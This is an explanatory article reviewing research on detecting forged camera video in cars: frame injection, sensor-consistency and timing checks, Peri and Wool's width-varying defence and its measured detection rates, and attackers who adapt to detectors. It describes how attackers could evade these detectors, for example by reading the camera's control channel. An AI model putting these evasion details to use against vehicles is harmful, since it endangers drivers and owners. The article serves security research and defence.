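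Comparing sensor data also requires data from the same moment. Cameras typically take 30 to 60 frames a second and lidars 10 to 20, so the software pairs each frame with the lidar scan whose timestamp is closest. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) showed that this pairing depends only on the timestamps, so genuine data with a false timestamp can be paired with data from another moment.

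Delaying the camera images by three frames reduced one program's car-tracking score by 73 per cent. Shahriar and colleagues argue that PercepGuard and PhyScout would miss such attacks, because objects in delayed data still move plausibly and a small delay creates no obvious conflict between the sensors.

Two sensors can agree and both be wrong. In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), a simulated attack gave the camera and the lidar matching evidence of an object that did not exist. Across 400 recorded scenes, the attack succeeded in 85.5 per cent of cases against a recognition program that combines data from both sensors. A consistency check would presumably also struggle to detect it, because the attack creates the agreement that the check tests for.

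### Two tasks on the same image

A car without lidar can still check a picture by comparing two interpretations of it. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) uses one neural network to draw a box around each object and another to mark the object's exact outline. Both networks also label the objects. The two should largely agree on a normal picture, but slight pixel changes that deceive one network often affect the other differently.

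Two detections match if their labels are the same and their areas overlap sufficiently, for instance if the shared area is more than half of the combined area. The detector divides the number of matches by the number of objects each network found, which gives two shares, a and b. The consistency score is

score = 2ab / (a + b)

Suppose the first network finds 10 objects, the second finds 8, and 6 of them match. The matching shares are 0.6 and 0.75, and the score is 0.67. If a manipulated picture makes the first network find 30 objects, of which only 2 match the second network's 8, the shares are 0.07 and 0.25 and the score drops to 0.11. The detector flags pictures whose score is below a threshold.

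Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 pictures from BDD100K and manipulated versions of them. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, and the best reached 0.999. The best pairs were networks of similar design. An attack on one usually worked on the other as well, but the two then detected different numbers of false objects in different places. When the attack also tried to make the two networks' outputs match, the AUC was still 0.95.

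The team also printed a stop sign with a pattern designed to hide it from the first network and drove towards it from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres the first network missed the sign, but the second still recognised it, and the detector logged an alarm.

All of these attacks make a network misinterpret a picture. If an attacker pastes a convincing stop sign into the video, the networks can interpret the picture correctly, so both should find a stop sign in the same place and the consistency score should stay high. I therefore expect this method to do badly against Peri and Wool's attack, which Chen and colleagues didn't test.

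### Signs and traffic lights

Peri and Wool's thief needs only to fake a stop sign or a red light, and both fakes are unusually hard to detect with a consistency check. As Chen and colleagues point out, the camera is the only sensor that can read a sign or determine the colour of a traffic light. Lidar might reveal that nothing solid stands where a false sign appears, but if an attacker recolours a real green light, the lidar and radar data will not change.

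Checking for changes over time helps somewhat in detecting manipulated signs. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes a driving system built on a language model that received seven successive frames. The first three showed a stop sign, but the attacker changed its label to a speed limit from the fourth onwards. The system detected the inconsistency and slowed down. Xu, Deng and Zhang's detector works on a similar principle. On a small ground vehicle, it raised an alarm when a patch made the recognition software relabel a stop sign as a sports ball while the points on the sign stayed in their expected positions.

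Both methods depend on the software having identified the sign correctly at first. They are also harder to apply to traffic lights, because a change from green to red may be an attack but is usually normal.

A map that lists traffic lights could contradict a false light at a junction that has none. The 2022 survey *SoK* describes software that uses the car's position to decide which part of the picture to search for lights. This software doesn't test whether the lights are genuine, and a false position can make it confuse one light with another. An ordinary map also doesn't give a light's current colour. Man and colleagues suggest maps as a further input to PercepGuard, but tested only the two velocities.

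A second camera could at least show the colour, if its view includes the same light. *AD$^2$* compares overlapping views in this way, but its tests didn't include false traffic lights. Man and colleagues mention an earlier method that also compares several cameras. They say it can detect attempts to blind a camera but remains vulnerable to other camera attacks. If the second camera is on the same Ethernet, the attacker may also be able to manipulate its images.

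### Does sensor fusion already solve the problem?

Many driving systems combine data from several sensors, a technique called sensor fusion. Unlike a consistency check, fusion is meant to produce the best overall estimate of what is around the car, and it can do so without reporting that two sensors disagreed.

Peri and Wool assume that other sensors won't override the camera. They base this on a "safety first" principle, by which many controllers prioritize possible dangers over agreement between sensors. Their only citation for this principle is work by Ben Nassi and colleagues with projected images. That is thin evidence for a claim about vehicles in general, since manufacturers can combine sensors in very different ways.

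The reasoning behind the principle is sound, though. The low-light example in *Seeing is Deceiving* shows why a controller can't safely ignore every object that only one sensor detects. The conference talk *Security of Sensor Fusion models under Sensor Physical Attacks* (2024) also supports the general conclusion. According to the talk, interference with one sensor can compromise fusion programs because they treat all their data as intact.

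Shahriar and colleagues found that object detection in the programs they tested depended mostly on lidar, while tracking depended mostly on the camera. Delaying the lidar by a single frame cut the score for detecting cars by up to 88.5 per cent. A false car in the video might therefore have little effect on a program that relies on lidar to find cars. These were research programs, and a production controller may weigh its sensors differently.

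Peri and Wool hardly need the "safety first" principle for signs and lights. Lidar and radar can't confirm that a light is red, so a controller that required their confirmation would never stop at a red light. Sensor fusion is more likely to help against a false car or pedestrian, because a real one should also appear in the lidar or radar data.

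## Can the defender test the stream by changing the camera's settings?

The detectors described so far only observe, so a forgery that resembles normal driving in everything they measure will get past them. An active detector changes a camera setting and checks whether the images show the change. If the detector sets the camera to produce a narrower picture and the next frames are as wide as before, those frames probably didn't come from that camera.

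The defender has to change the setting at random, because an attacker who could predict the change could prepare false images that already show it. Randomness also helps detect replayed footage, since a frame recorded a minute ago shows the setting used then, which may not match the current one. The counter on an authenticated link exposes old packets in much the same way, but here the camera needs no secret key.

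With an active detector, the defender also knows in advance what each genuine frame should show. This avoids one of the main difficulties of image checks, which is deciding whether fog or a tunnel exit is unusual enough to be suspicious.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers first tried this on simpler sensors. PyCRA, a scheme from 2015, protects active sensors, which send out a signal and measure what comes back, as radar does. It switches the outgoing signal off at random moments. A genuine echo then disappears, so an attacker who keeps transmitting is exposed. *Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker could bypass PyCRA completely, first by theoretical analysis and then on a medical drop counter, using a cheap microcontroller and a few crude electrical parts. The paper points out that whatever an active sensor emits also reaches the attacker, so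 the test works only if the attacker reacts too slowly. *NoiSense* (Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa, 2017) identified individual sensors in water plants by the faint noise in their readings, with an accuracy of 90 to 97 per cent. A replay would pass this check because it reproduces the noise. The paper therefore proposed a second device that sends a water-level sensor a false echo at random times, close enough to the true level to be harmless but with a different noise pattern. An attacker would need about a minute to notice the new pattern and imitate it. This part of *NoiSense* is a proposal supported by argument, and a minute is far too long for a car, which a false sign could stop in under six seconds.

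A more closely related method tests the webcams people use to prove their identity online by showing their face. An impostor can replace the webcam with software that supplies a prepared video. In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) tried to detect such software by asking the camera for a series of frame heights and frame rates, some of them absurd, such as heights of 11 or 10,001 pixels. For each request, they recorded what the browser reported, what the camera delivered and how long the change took.

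Hardware usually needs time to change its settings. In one pair of sessions, the real webcam took more than 50 times as long as the virtual one to apply four of the six requested frame heights. The virtual camera also stopped following requests at 640 by 360 pixels, while the real one went up to 1920 by 1080.

Across some 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, however, the differences were much less clear. The detectors had an AUC above 0.9, but at a threshold that missed 10 per cent of attacks, they rejected 14.6 per cent of genuine sessions. Reducing the misses to 1 per cent meant rejecting 68.3 per cent of genuine sessions. Errors were common because real webcams, browsers and drivers respond in so many ways that no single response identifies a real camera. Detection should be easier in a car, because the detector deals with one known camera and can send requests that have an exact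 correct response.

### A different width for every frame

Peri and Wool developed such a test for the Kia's front camera. They considered changing the exposure time or the gain, which amplifies the sensor's signal, but both mainly change the picture's brightness. A detector would have to distinguish the requested change from one caused by a passing cloud or a bridge. A frame's width is much easier to check, because it appears as a number in the frame's opening packet.

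Their method, the width-varying defence, asks the camera to make each frame slightly narrower than the maximum by a random amount:

1. A defence unit on the car's network generates b random bits for the next frame. With two bits, for example, it gets 00, 01, 10 or 11.
2. It reads the bits as a number k, from 0 to 2^b − 1, and calculates the width as 1936 − 2k pixels. Two bits therefore give four possible widths: 1936, 1934, 1932 and 1930.
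3. It sends this width to the camera over the control channel.
4. The camera records a frame at the new width and states the width in the opening packet.
5. The defence unit compares the stated width with the last two widths it requested, and flags the frame if it matches neither.

The widths go down in steps of two because the sensor's colour filters repeat in blocks of two by two pixels, and an odd width would cut a block in half.

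The random bits come from RC4, an old encryption algorithm that Peri and Wool use only to generate a sequence that an outsider can't predict. The camera just carries out each request, however the sequence is produced, so the defence can rely on a secret that the camera and the controller don't have to share.

The defence unit accepts two widths because its requests aren't synchronised with the camera. A request may arrive too late to change the next frame, which then keeps the previous width. In preliminary observations, Peri and Wool found either no delay or a delay of one frame.

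### Why a false whole frame raises an alarm

In full-frame injection, the attacker has to state a width without seeing the requests, and has no time to rebuild a prepared picture for a new one. In Peri and Wool's tests, every false frame was 1936 pixels wide. The following example, with invented requests, uses two random bits:

| Frame | Last two widths requested | Width received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
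| Genuine | 1934, 1930 | 1930 | Accepted |
| Genuine, one request behind | 1930, 1932 | 1930 | Accepted |
| False | 1932, 1934 | 1936 | Flagged |
| False | 1934, 1936 | 1936 | Accepted |
| False | 1936, 1930 | 1936 | Accepted |
| False | 1930, 1932 | 1936 | Flagged |

Any particular request has a 1 in 4 chance of being 1936, and so a 3 in 4 chance of being something else. The defence unit flags a false frame only if both remembered requests were something else, which has a chance of 3/4 × 3/4, or 56 per cent. With b bits there are 2^b equally likely widths, and the chance becomes

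chance of flagging one false whole frame = (1 − 1/2^b)²

This gives 25 per cent for one bit, 56 for two and 77 for three. Allowing for a late camera lowers these figures. If the camera always responded at once and the unit could accept only the latest width, they would be 50, 75 and 87.5 per cent.

The example also shows that false frames tend to get through in pairs, because a request for 1936 stays in the unit's memory for two frames. In the road tests, the most common run of undetected false frames was two frames long.

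### Why a false stripe or patch falls apart

Stripe and patch injection leave the genuine opening packet in place, so the stated width is correct and the defence raises no alarm. But the attacker prepares the false rows for a particular width, and the picture is damaged if that width doesn't match the real one.

The Kia's camera sends a frame as one long list of pixels, and the receiving software cuts the list into rows of the stated width. Suppose a tiny false picture has rows of 10 pixels and a vertical line in the second column. The line occupies positions 2, 12, 22 and 32. If the receiver cuts the list into rows of 8, those positions fall in columns 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the line becomes diagonal.

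At full size, a mismatch of two pixels moves each row of the false picture two pixels further sideways than the row above. A stop sign 100 pixels tall would lean by about 200 pixels from top to bottom. The largest mismatch in the three-bit version, 14 pixels, would stretch it across 1,400 pixels, most of the width of the frame.

The colours can change too. One row of the sensor's filters alternates between red and green, and the next between green and blue. When part of the false picture runs past the end of its row, it lands in the next one, where the software reads its red pixels as green. Two of Peri and Wool's examples show a slanting stop sign that has turned green.

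For a stripe, the mismatch that matters is between the widths of the prepared picture and the current frame, whereas for a patch it is between the widths of the previous and current genuine frames, because the attacker copies the background from the previous one. If the previous frame was 1930 pixels wide and the current one is 1936, the false rows are too short and the sign leans the other way.

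In both cases the widths agree by luck once in 2^b attempts on average, so

chance of spoiling one partial injection = 1 − 1/2^b

or 50, 75 and 87.5 per cent for one, two and three bits. There is no square in this formula because the defence unit's memory plays no part. The receiver uses whatever width the current frame really has.

The defence detects only whole false frames. It protects against stripes and patches without detecting them, so the controller receives a frame with a garbled band across it and no warning of interference. The genuine part of the scene behind that band is also lost.

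### Whole frames in the road test

Peri and Wool tested the defence in May and June 2024, in town and on highways, by day and by night. They lowered the camera's rate to 5 frames a second for the experiment, and the recordings contain 26,232 frames, or 1.46 hours of video. In half of the recordings, they injected whole false frames live for several seconds, for a total of 3,871 false frames.

| Random bits | Predicted share flagged | Measured, by driving condition | Measured, all conditions together |
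|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 16–19% | 17% |
| 2 | 56% | 39–44% | 43% |
| 3 | 77% | 69–75% | 73% |

All twelve measurements, one for each number of bits in each driving condition, are below the theory's prediction, although Peri and Wool consider the match close. With three bits it is close, and the difference could be chance. But the one-bit version flagged only two thirds as many false frames as predicted, and that result comes from 1,764 false frames, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

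They don't explain the shortfall. The timing may have been looser than the formula assumes. If the unit had in effect accepted any of the last three widths, the predictions would be 12.5, 42 and 67 per cent. The measured totals lie between these figures and the original predictions. This is a guess, and other faults in the timing or the random sequence could also have lowered the rates.

Driving conditions made little difference, as expected for a test that doesn't depend on the scene. There is little evidence for highways at night, however, where the three-bit version was tested on only 26 false frames.

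The defender misses about a quarter of the false frames, but this matters little if the thief needs many in a row to go undetected. In the three-bit tests, no more than four false frames in a row escaped detection.

### Stop signs in stripes and patches

Peri and Wool simulated partial injections by editing the recordings afterwards. They took 204 photographs of stop signs from Mapillary, a public collection of road signs from around the world, and used only signs that their recognition program, MobileNet, could already find. They then put a randomly chosen sign into the upper part of each genuine frame, once as a stripe and once as a patch in the top right-hand corner. They counted a frame as a success for the defence if MobileNet's confidence in a sign there was below 0.3.

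The defence almost always succeeded when the widths differed. Most of its failures came at a mismatch of two pixels, the smallest possible, which slants the sign but sometimes leaves it recognisable. When the widths happened to match, MobileNet usually found the sign, as expected. But it missed some of the undistorted patches, and each miss counts as a success for the defence even though the changed width did not cause it.

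Small mismatches are more common for patches than for stripes. If the defence uses three bits, a frame is exactly two pixels narrower than the maximum width, for which the stripe was prepared, in 1 case out of 8 (12.5 per cent). For patches, the mismatch is between two successive random widths, which differ by exactly two pixels in 14 cases out of 64 (22 per cent). This might help explain why the longest successful sequences were more frequent with patches.

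The results also depend on MobileNet. A recognition program that copes better with slanted or discoloured signs would help the car read damaged signs but weaken the defence. The distortion test used only stop signs, so it doesn't show how well the method would spoil the image of a red light. A light is smaller than a sign and covers fewer rows, so it would slant less from top to bottom.

### How long could a false sign last?

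Peri and Wool report the longest successful sequences for the three-bit version as if the camera had been running at 20 frames a second:

| Injection | Longest success | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | 0.2 seconds (4 frames) | 0.19% |
| Stripe | 0.15 seconds (3 frames) | 0.19% |
| Patch | 0.15 seconds (3 frames) | 0.85% |

Even the longest sequence was less than a tenth of the 2.58 seconds, or 52 frames, that the thief needs at the very least.

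The conversion to 20 frames a second favours the defence. The actual recordings ran at 5 frames a second, so four frames last 0.8 seconds and 2.58 seconds is only 13 frames. In the actual test, therefore, the false picture lasted almost a third of the necessary time, which still leaves a comfortable margin.

For longer sequences, Peri and Wool rely on theory. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, they give the average number of attempts before r successes in a row as

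average number of attempts = 1 + 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^r

With one random bit, p is 1/2. If five good frames in a row (a quarter of a second) were enough, the sum would be 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 frames, or about 3 seconds of trying. The average wait rises to about a minute with two bits and to half an hour or more with three. If 52 good frames in a row were needed, the wait would be about 15 million years even with one bit.

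These waiting times are for stripes and patches, since they assume p = 1/2^b. A whole frame is more likely to get through, because the defence unit accepts two widths. With one bit, a whole frame has a 75 per cent chance of getting through, and the same formula gives a wait of about a week for 52 frames. The real wait would be shorter, because undetected frames come in pairs and aren't independent.

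Waiting time is also a more natural measure for partial injections than for whole frames, because an attacker who sends stripes or patches raises no alarm and could keep trying. An attacker who sends whole frames would normally trigger an alarm within the first few frames, so the waiting time hardly matters if the car responds to the alarm.

The calculation assumes that the controller must recognise the sign in all 52 frames. Some controllers might tolerate gaps, for example by remembering a sign briefly after it disappears. With the three-bit version, one partial injection in eight still gets through undistorted, or about two and a half per second at 20 frames per second. That would be harmless if the software needs an unbroken sequence, but Sahu and colleagues found that blurring only one frame in eleven was enough to spoil a simulated drive. Their attack blurred the whole picture, so the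 comparison isn't direct, but it is a reason to test the assumption on a real controller.

### What the defence costs

The most visible drawback is that the picture loses a strip at its edge. Three bits remove an average of 7 of the 1,936 columns and at most 14, or 0.7 per cent of the width. Peri and Wool say that people watching the video hardly notice. Each further bit roughly doubles the loss and adds less benefit than the one before. Five bits would remove up to 62 columns and raise the predicted detection rate for whole frames from 77 to 94 per cent.

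Peri and Wool also considered varying the height along with the width. This adds random bits without removing as many columns, which makes an entirely false frame easier to detect. It doesn't make stripes and patches any easier to detect, because the height doesn't affect where each row begins.

Losing a few columns is unlikely to stop software from recognising a sign, but it could disturb software that measures movement. If a camera removed columns from the left edge, the whole picture would shift by up to 14 pixels from one frame to the next. The lamp post in the earlier example moved by only 3.8 pixels as the car approached it. Removing columns from the right edge would avoid the shift. The published tests cover only sign recognition, so the effect on lane keeping or distance estimates is unknown.

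Peri and Wool don't report a false-alarm rate, which is a more serious gap. The recordings include 22,361 genuine frames, enough for a useful estimate of how often the defence flags real video. In principle the rate should be very low as long as the camera is never more than one request behind. If it falls further behind, the frame's width is unrelated to the last two requests, and the three-bit version will flag a genuine frame with the same 77 per cent probability as a false one.

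The road test ran at 5 frames a second, which gives the camera 200 milliseconds between frames to apply a new width, compared with 50 milliseconds at 20 frames a second. A change that takes 120 milliseconds would be at most one frame late in the test but two or three frames late at the higher rate. The defence unit could compensate by storing more widths, but storing four instead of two lowers the predicted detection rate for three bits from 77 to 59 per cent. A test at 20 frames a second would show whether this is a problem in practice.

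The method also needs a camera that accepts a new width for every frame. The Kia's Prosilica camera, the only model Peri and Wool tested the defence on, does so at least at 5 frames a second. The defence unit would have to share the control channel with the controller without either overriding the other's settings.

Compressed video is probably the largest obstacle to wider use. A false stripe breaks up in the Kia because the video is a plain list of pixels, and a compressed stream doesn't have that structure. Many compression methods also describe a frame partly by how it differs from earlier ones, which is difficult if the frames keep changing size. Peri and Wool leave compressed formats such as H.264 to future work. The Genesis and BMW cameras in the earlier experiments both compress their video, so the current defence may not suit either car.

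The defence works only if the attacker cannot see the requests. Peri and Wool acknowledge that someone who can read the control channel could defeat it.

Peri and Wool published a later version of the paper in 2025 at the workshops of EuroS&P, a European security conference. No other team appears to have repeated the experiment, so the evidence for the width-varying defence comes from one car with one camera.

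## How do the detectors fare against an attacker who knows them?

In most tests so far, the attacker made no attempt to evade the detector. For example, the injected video in TOW-IDS was recorded before X-SPUR existed, so it can't have been designed to evade that detector. A real attacker could learn how a detector works from the published papers and choose a manipulation to avoid it. Far fewer experiments have included this kind of adaptive attacker.

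### Knowledge, access and speed

The attacker's options depend on knowledge, access and speed. Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of knowledge in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*. A white-box attacker has the detector's design, parameters and training data. A grey-box attacker has the training data but not the design. A black-box attacker has neither and must train a substitute detector on traffic from a similar car, hoping that attacks that evade the substitute will also evade the real one.

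An attacker's access covers the channels they can read and the channels they can change. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2026), a theoretical analysis of attacks on steering, treats these as separate resources called disclosure and disruption. The distinction matters for cameras because reading a channel can be enough to defeat a detector, even if the attacker can't change it.

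Speed is how much the attacker can calculate and send before the next frame is due. At 20 frames a second, a frame is due every 50 milliseconds. In the table, "offline" means that the researchers altered recordings or simulated data without this deadline.

| Detector and source | Knowledge of the detector | Access | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header rules and frame comparisons, Peri and Wool | None | Video, and pausing the camera | Sends a prepared picture | Several checks raised alarms |
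| Frame comparisons, Peri and Wool | None | Video | Reuses the previous frame | No better than guessing at patches on BDD100K |
| Width-varying defence with three bits, Peri and Wool | None used | Video, and pausing the camera | Can't rewrite the current frame | Flagged 73% of false whole frames |
| Width-varying defence, Peri and Wool | Full | Video, and reading the width requests | Can't rewrite the current frame | Fails, by the designers' own account |
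| PercepGuard, Man and colleagues | Informed | Camera | Offline | Detected 86% with the largest patches |
| Two tasks on one image, Chen and colleagues | Informed | Camera | Offline | AUC of 0.95 |
| AD², Sahu and colleagues | None | Camera | Offline | Classified every sample correctly |
| Six CAN bus detectors, Longari and colleagues | White-box | One computer on the bus | Offline | Detection rate fell by 31 points on average |
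| Same six detectors, Longari and colleagues | Grey-box or black-box | One computer on the bus | Offline | Detection rate fell by 10 points on average |

The rows come from different detectors and different data, so they can't be ranked against each other. Only the two rows from Longari and colleagues isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge of the detector, because everything else in that experiment stayed the same.

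### How little it takes to pass the passive checks

Peri and Wool conclude that their passive checks are effective against naive attackers, but that slightly more sophisticated attackers can evade the checks "quite easily". To evade the header rules, an attacker listens to the stream and keeps the false frames' numbers and timestamps in line with it, instead of sending a fixed set of packets. This takes some speed, but very little compared with rewriting a picture of more than two million pixels. They didn't measure how the header rules perform against such an attacker, so this part of their conclusion rests on reasoning.

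Peri and Wool tested the two image checks, and patches got past both on BDD100K. Nobody had designed those patches to evade a colour histogram or a point tracker, so the attacker in these tests was careful but not adaptive. An attacker who also adapted the patch to the detector should do at least as well, so these results are probably the best the two checks can achieve.

### What "non-adaptive" means in the width-varying defence

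Peri and Wool's active defence relies on the attacker being too slow to rewrite the current frame and unable to use the control channel, which carries the width requests. They call this attacker "non-adaptive", meaning only that the attacker can't use the control channel. Someone who has read the whole paper and knows every possible width would still count as non-adaptive, though elsewhere in security research the word usually describes an attacker who doesn't take the defence into account.

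The defence doesn't depend on keeping the method secret, because knowing that the widths are random doesn't reveal the next one. However, an attacker who can read the requests can defeat it without being any faster than the attacker Peri and Wool tested, so the limit on the attacker's speed gives no protection once the limit on access is gone.

The access limit is hard to accept without more evidence. In the Kia, the video and the width requests travel over the same Ethernet, to and from the same camera. A switch normally delivers a packet only to its addressee, so a hijacked computer doesn't automatically see all the traffic. But Peri and Wool assume that their attacker has overcome this for the video, and their attack program captured traffic in both directions between the camera and the controller. They don't describe anything that would keep the requests private. Encryption could, but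 the camera would then need a key, which the defence was meant to avoid.

The assumed limit on how fast an attacker can alter video is more plausible, but weaker than it appears. Yeo and colleagues altered a BMW camera's video in real time, using a workstation spliced into the cable. In August 2026, Hasan and colleagues reported near-real-time editing of video from a fixed roadside camera, but their method needs a stationary background, which a moving car's camera doesn't have.

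A hijacked infotainment computer is also much weaker than a workstation or the data-centre processor that Hasan and colleagues used. For now, Peri and Wool's assumption probably holds for demanding edits on ordinary vehicle hardware. It may not last, because cars stay on the road for many years and the computers in new ones keep getting faster. The real deadline is also uncertain, because it depends on how much delay the controller tolerates, which Peri and Wool didn't measure.

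### What knowledge of the detector is worth

The most systematic evidence on how an attacker's knowledge affects detection comes from the CAN bus, where messages carry values such as engine speed rather than pictures. Longari and colleagues tested six neural networks that predict or reconstruct messages and flag those that differ too much from the network's output. The autoencoders for video packets work on the same principle. The team altered malicious messages to lower the detector's score and measured how many it still caught.

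The strongest of three alteration methods lowered the average detection rate by 30.9 percentage points when the attacker knew everything about the detector. The drop was 10.4 points when the attacker had only the training data and also when the attacker had neither the data nor the detector's design, so the training data alone gave almost no advantage.

The choice of detector also mattered. CANdito, the most complex of the six, detected 71 per cent of the altered messages from the white-box attacker and 73 per cent from the black-box attacker, averaged over all the attacks and methods. The simplest network detected 35 and 51 per cent respectively.

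Results also varied with the data. On one set of recordings, in which the signals were nearly constant and the original attacks were easy to detect, two of the three alteration methods had no effect. The third reduced some detectors' detection rates by about 85 percentage points. A designer who had tried only the other two would have wrongly concluded that the detectors were immune.

Some alterations made the attack easier to detect. A replayed message is already a copy of normal traffic, so changing it can only make it stand out. Longari and colleagues report that detection of one attack rose by as much as 17 points after alteration. But some of that rise occurs where the average alteration rounds to zero, so it may come from a mismatch in the baseline rather than from the alterations.

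In other cases the altered messages passed the detector, but the false value was so close to the one the real sensor would have sent that the result was "almost identical to not carrying out any attack". On the CAN bus, then, a detector that forces false values to look normal limits the harm even when it raises no alarm. The same reasoning doesn't work for a stop sign in a video, because a normal stop sign is what the thief wants the controller to see.

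Calculating the alterations also takes many rounds, which is too slow for live CAN traffic, so the team tested whether an attacker could prepare the messages in advance. For two of the twelve message types, whose signals change slowly, prepared sequences succeeded about 95 per cent of the time if enough of the preceding traffic matched. For the other ten, prepared sequences worked reliably only when the traffic was almost identical to the traffic they were made for. The whole experiment used recordings, so it couldn't show how a car would have reacted.

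Longari and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment by Li, Lin and Xiong that is closer to a camera link because it used in-vehicle Ethernet. When the attacks were altered, the share that a recurrent neural network detected fell to as little as 2 per cent. It returned to nearly 98 per cent after the team retrained the neural network with examples of altered attacks. That recovery applies to the alterations in the training examples, and an attacker who knows the retrained neural network can look for new ones.

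An attacker's ignorance of the vehicle seems to protect it even less than ignorance of the detector does. Two papers from late 2026 describe attacks on vehicle signals that need no mathematical model of how the car moves. In *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the car strayed up to 2.51 metres and spent 3.37 seconds outside its lane corridor, while two published detectors, CANet and INDRA, flagged 0.1 per cent of the data. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026), the car was outside its corridor for 9.21 of the 9.6 seconds under attack. CANet flagged 2.1 per cent of samples and INDRA 1.6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for each on normal traffic. Neither attack involved camera images, so these figures don't apply directly to manipulated camera data.

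### The argument from the absence of a secret

A general argument suggests that a sufficiently capable attacker can evade any detector that has no secret. It goes as follows:

1. The detector calculates a score from the data it receives and raises an alarm if the score is abnormal.
2. Nothing in this calculation is secret, so an attacker who has learned it can calculate the same score.
3. The attacker can therefore test forgeries in private and discard any that would raise an alarm.
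4. At least one forgery passes the test and still has the desired effect on the car.
5. The attacker can find that forgery and deliver it in time.

If all five statements are true, the detector fails. Cryptographic authentication makes the second one false, because an attacker who knows the algorithm still doesn't know the key. A detector without a key has to rely on one of the other four being false.

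A manufacturer could try to make the second statement false by keeping the detector's design secret. The CAN bus results show that secrecy helps, since the black-box attacker reduced detection by only a third as much as the white-box attacker. But every car of the same model would probably run the same software, so a thief could buy one, study it, and use what they learn against all the others. If each car had its own cryptographic key, a key extracted from one car wouldn't work on the others.

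A detector can also use data that the attacker can't see. PercepGuard does this if it receives the car's speed over a CAN bus that the attacker can't reach. The width-varying defence uses a secret, the next random width, but sends it to the camera unprotected. In both cases, security depends on the attacker's lack of access.

Whether the fourth statement is true depends on what the attacker wants. It was often false for attacks on the CAN bus, where the messages that passed the detector no longer did any harm. It is much more likely to be true of a fake road sign, which can look entirely normal and still stop the car.

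An attacker must also be able to produce and deliver the forgery, which physics can limit, as can time and access. Sahu and colleagues didn't test AD², their detector for blurred, striped and faintly altered images, against an attacker who knew about it. They argue that evading it would take very precise acoustic or electromagnetic patterns, which are difficult to produce amid environmental noise and background electromagnetic waves.

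This is a sensible reason to expect difficulty with the blur and the coloured strips, which an attacker has to create from outside the camera. It doesn't apply to the third attack in their study, which changes the digital image directly, or to an attacker on the vehicle's network, who can set every pixel in a forged packet to an exact value. Sahu and colleagues also suggest that adaptive attacks may need too much computation for a practical real-time system. That may be true, but it relies on the speed assumption again, and they give no measurements to support it.

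### A theoretical limit on detection

*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) examines mathematically whether a forgery could pass every possible detector. One example is a car that uses camera images to stay in its lane. The attacker replaces the images with ones that show the car in a slightly different position, and changes the other sensor readings to match if necessary. The controller responds to the false position, so the car gradually drifts off course while the data look like those from a car driving normally.

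Khazraei and colleagues call an attack ε-stealthy if every detector, however clever, satisfies

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + ε

If ε is zero, the detector does no better than guessing. If ε is 0.05, a detector that raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal cases can detect at most 6 per cent of attacks.

They then connect ε to a property of the data. Normal driving produces some readings often and others rarely, and so does driving under attack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much these two patterns differ, and is zero if they are identical. An attack is ε-stealthy if

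divergence ≤ log(1 / (1 − ε²))

For an ε of 0.05, the divergence must be at most about 0.0025. This condition is the same for every detector. If the two patterns are close enough, better software can't separate them, because the data don't contain the necessary information.

Khazraei and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, attacks exist that satisfy this and still push the system far from where it should be. If the attacker knows the vehicle's true position and motion exactly, they can make ε as close to zero as they like. A controller that quickly returns the car to its course can make an attack easier to hide, because it also makes the false data settle quickly into a normal pattern. The danger is also greater for a system that would quickly go off course without its controller, because the attacker needs less time.

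This is a worst case, because Khazraei and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge of the system and enough computing power to plan ahead. The attacker must produce the images that the camera would have recorded from the false position, and may need to control other sensors too. Peri and Wool assume a much weaker attacker, who can't rewrite the current frame or reach the CAN bus.

The theory also assumes a detector that receives positions estimated from the images and other sensor readings, but not the packet headers or arrival times that detectors in a car can use. This detector doesn't change the camera's settings, so the result doesn't directly limit active detectors, which do. The theory concerns a vehicle that drifts off its intended course. A false stop sign works differently, but it raises the same difficulty if a real sign could plausibly have stood there.

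### The record of similar detectors

Image recognition researchers have faced a similar problem with adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that cause a neural network to misinterpret them. Many teams have built detectors for such images. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks against these detectors are possible, and cite a 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten of them. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen newer defences, even though the designers had tried to test them against attackers who knew how they worked.

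Those attackers could usually change any pixel and take as long as they needed, so their task was easier than Peri and Wool's. The record is still a good reason to be wary of results like AD²'s perfect score, because a detector can do extremely well against attackers who ignore it and still fail against one who takes it into account.

Two camera detectors, PercepGuard and Chen and colleagues' comparison of two interpretations, kept working fairly well when the attack was also designed to evade them. But both results come from the detectors' own designers, who have less reason than an attacker to keep looking for a weakness. When *FlyTrap* tested PercepGuard with a different kind of attack, PercepGuard missed nearly everything. A designer's own adaptive test is much better than none, but it is safer to treat the result as an upper estimate of how well the detector works.

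### Is a detector still useful if an expert can beat it?

Peri and Wool describe the width-varying defence as a "significant barrier" to attackers who have to work in real time, and consider its simplicity an advantage. If stealing a car also requires access to the control channel, some thieves will lack the skill and others will find an easier target, so the defence can reduce thefts without stopping every thief.

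This is a reasonable reply, but it applies better to some detectors than to others. Once somebody has worked out how to avoid a published histogram check, the same software could work on every car of the model, and less skilled thieves could buy it. But an attacker has to gain access to another channel or sensor separately in each car. A detector that relies on the attacker's lack of access should therefore remain more useful after publication than one that relies on the attacker's ignorance.

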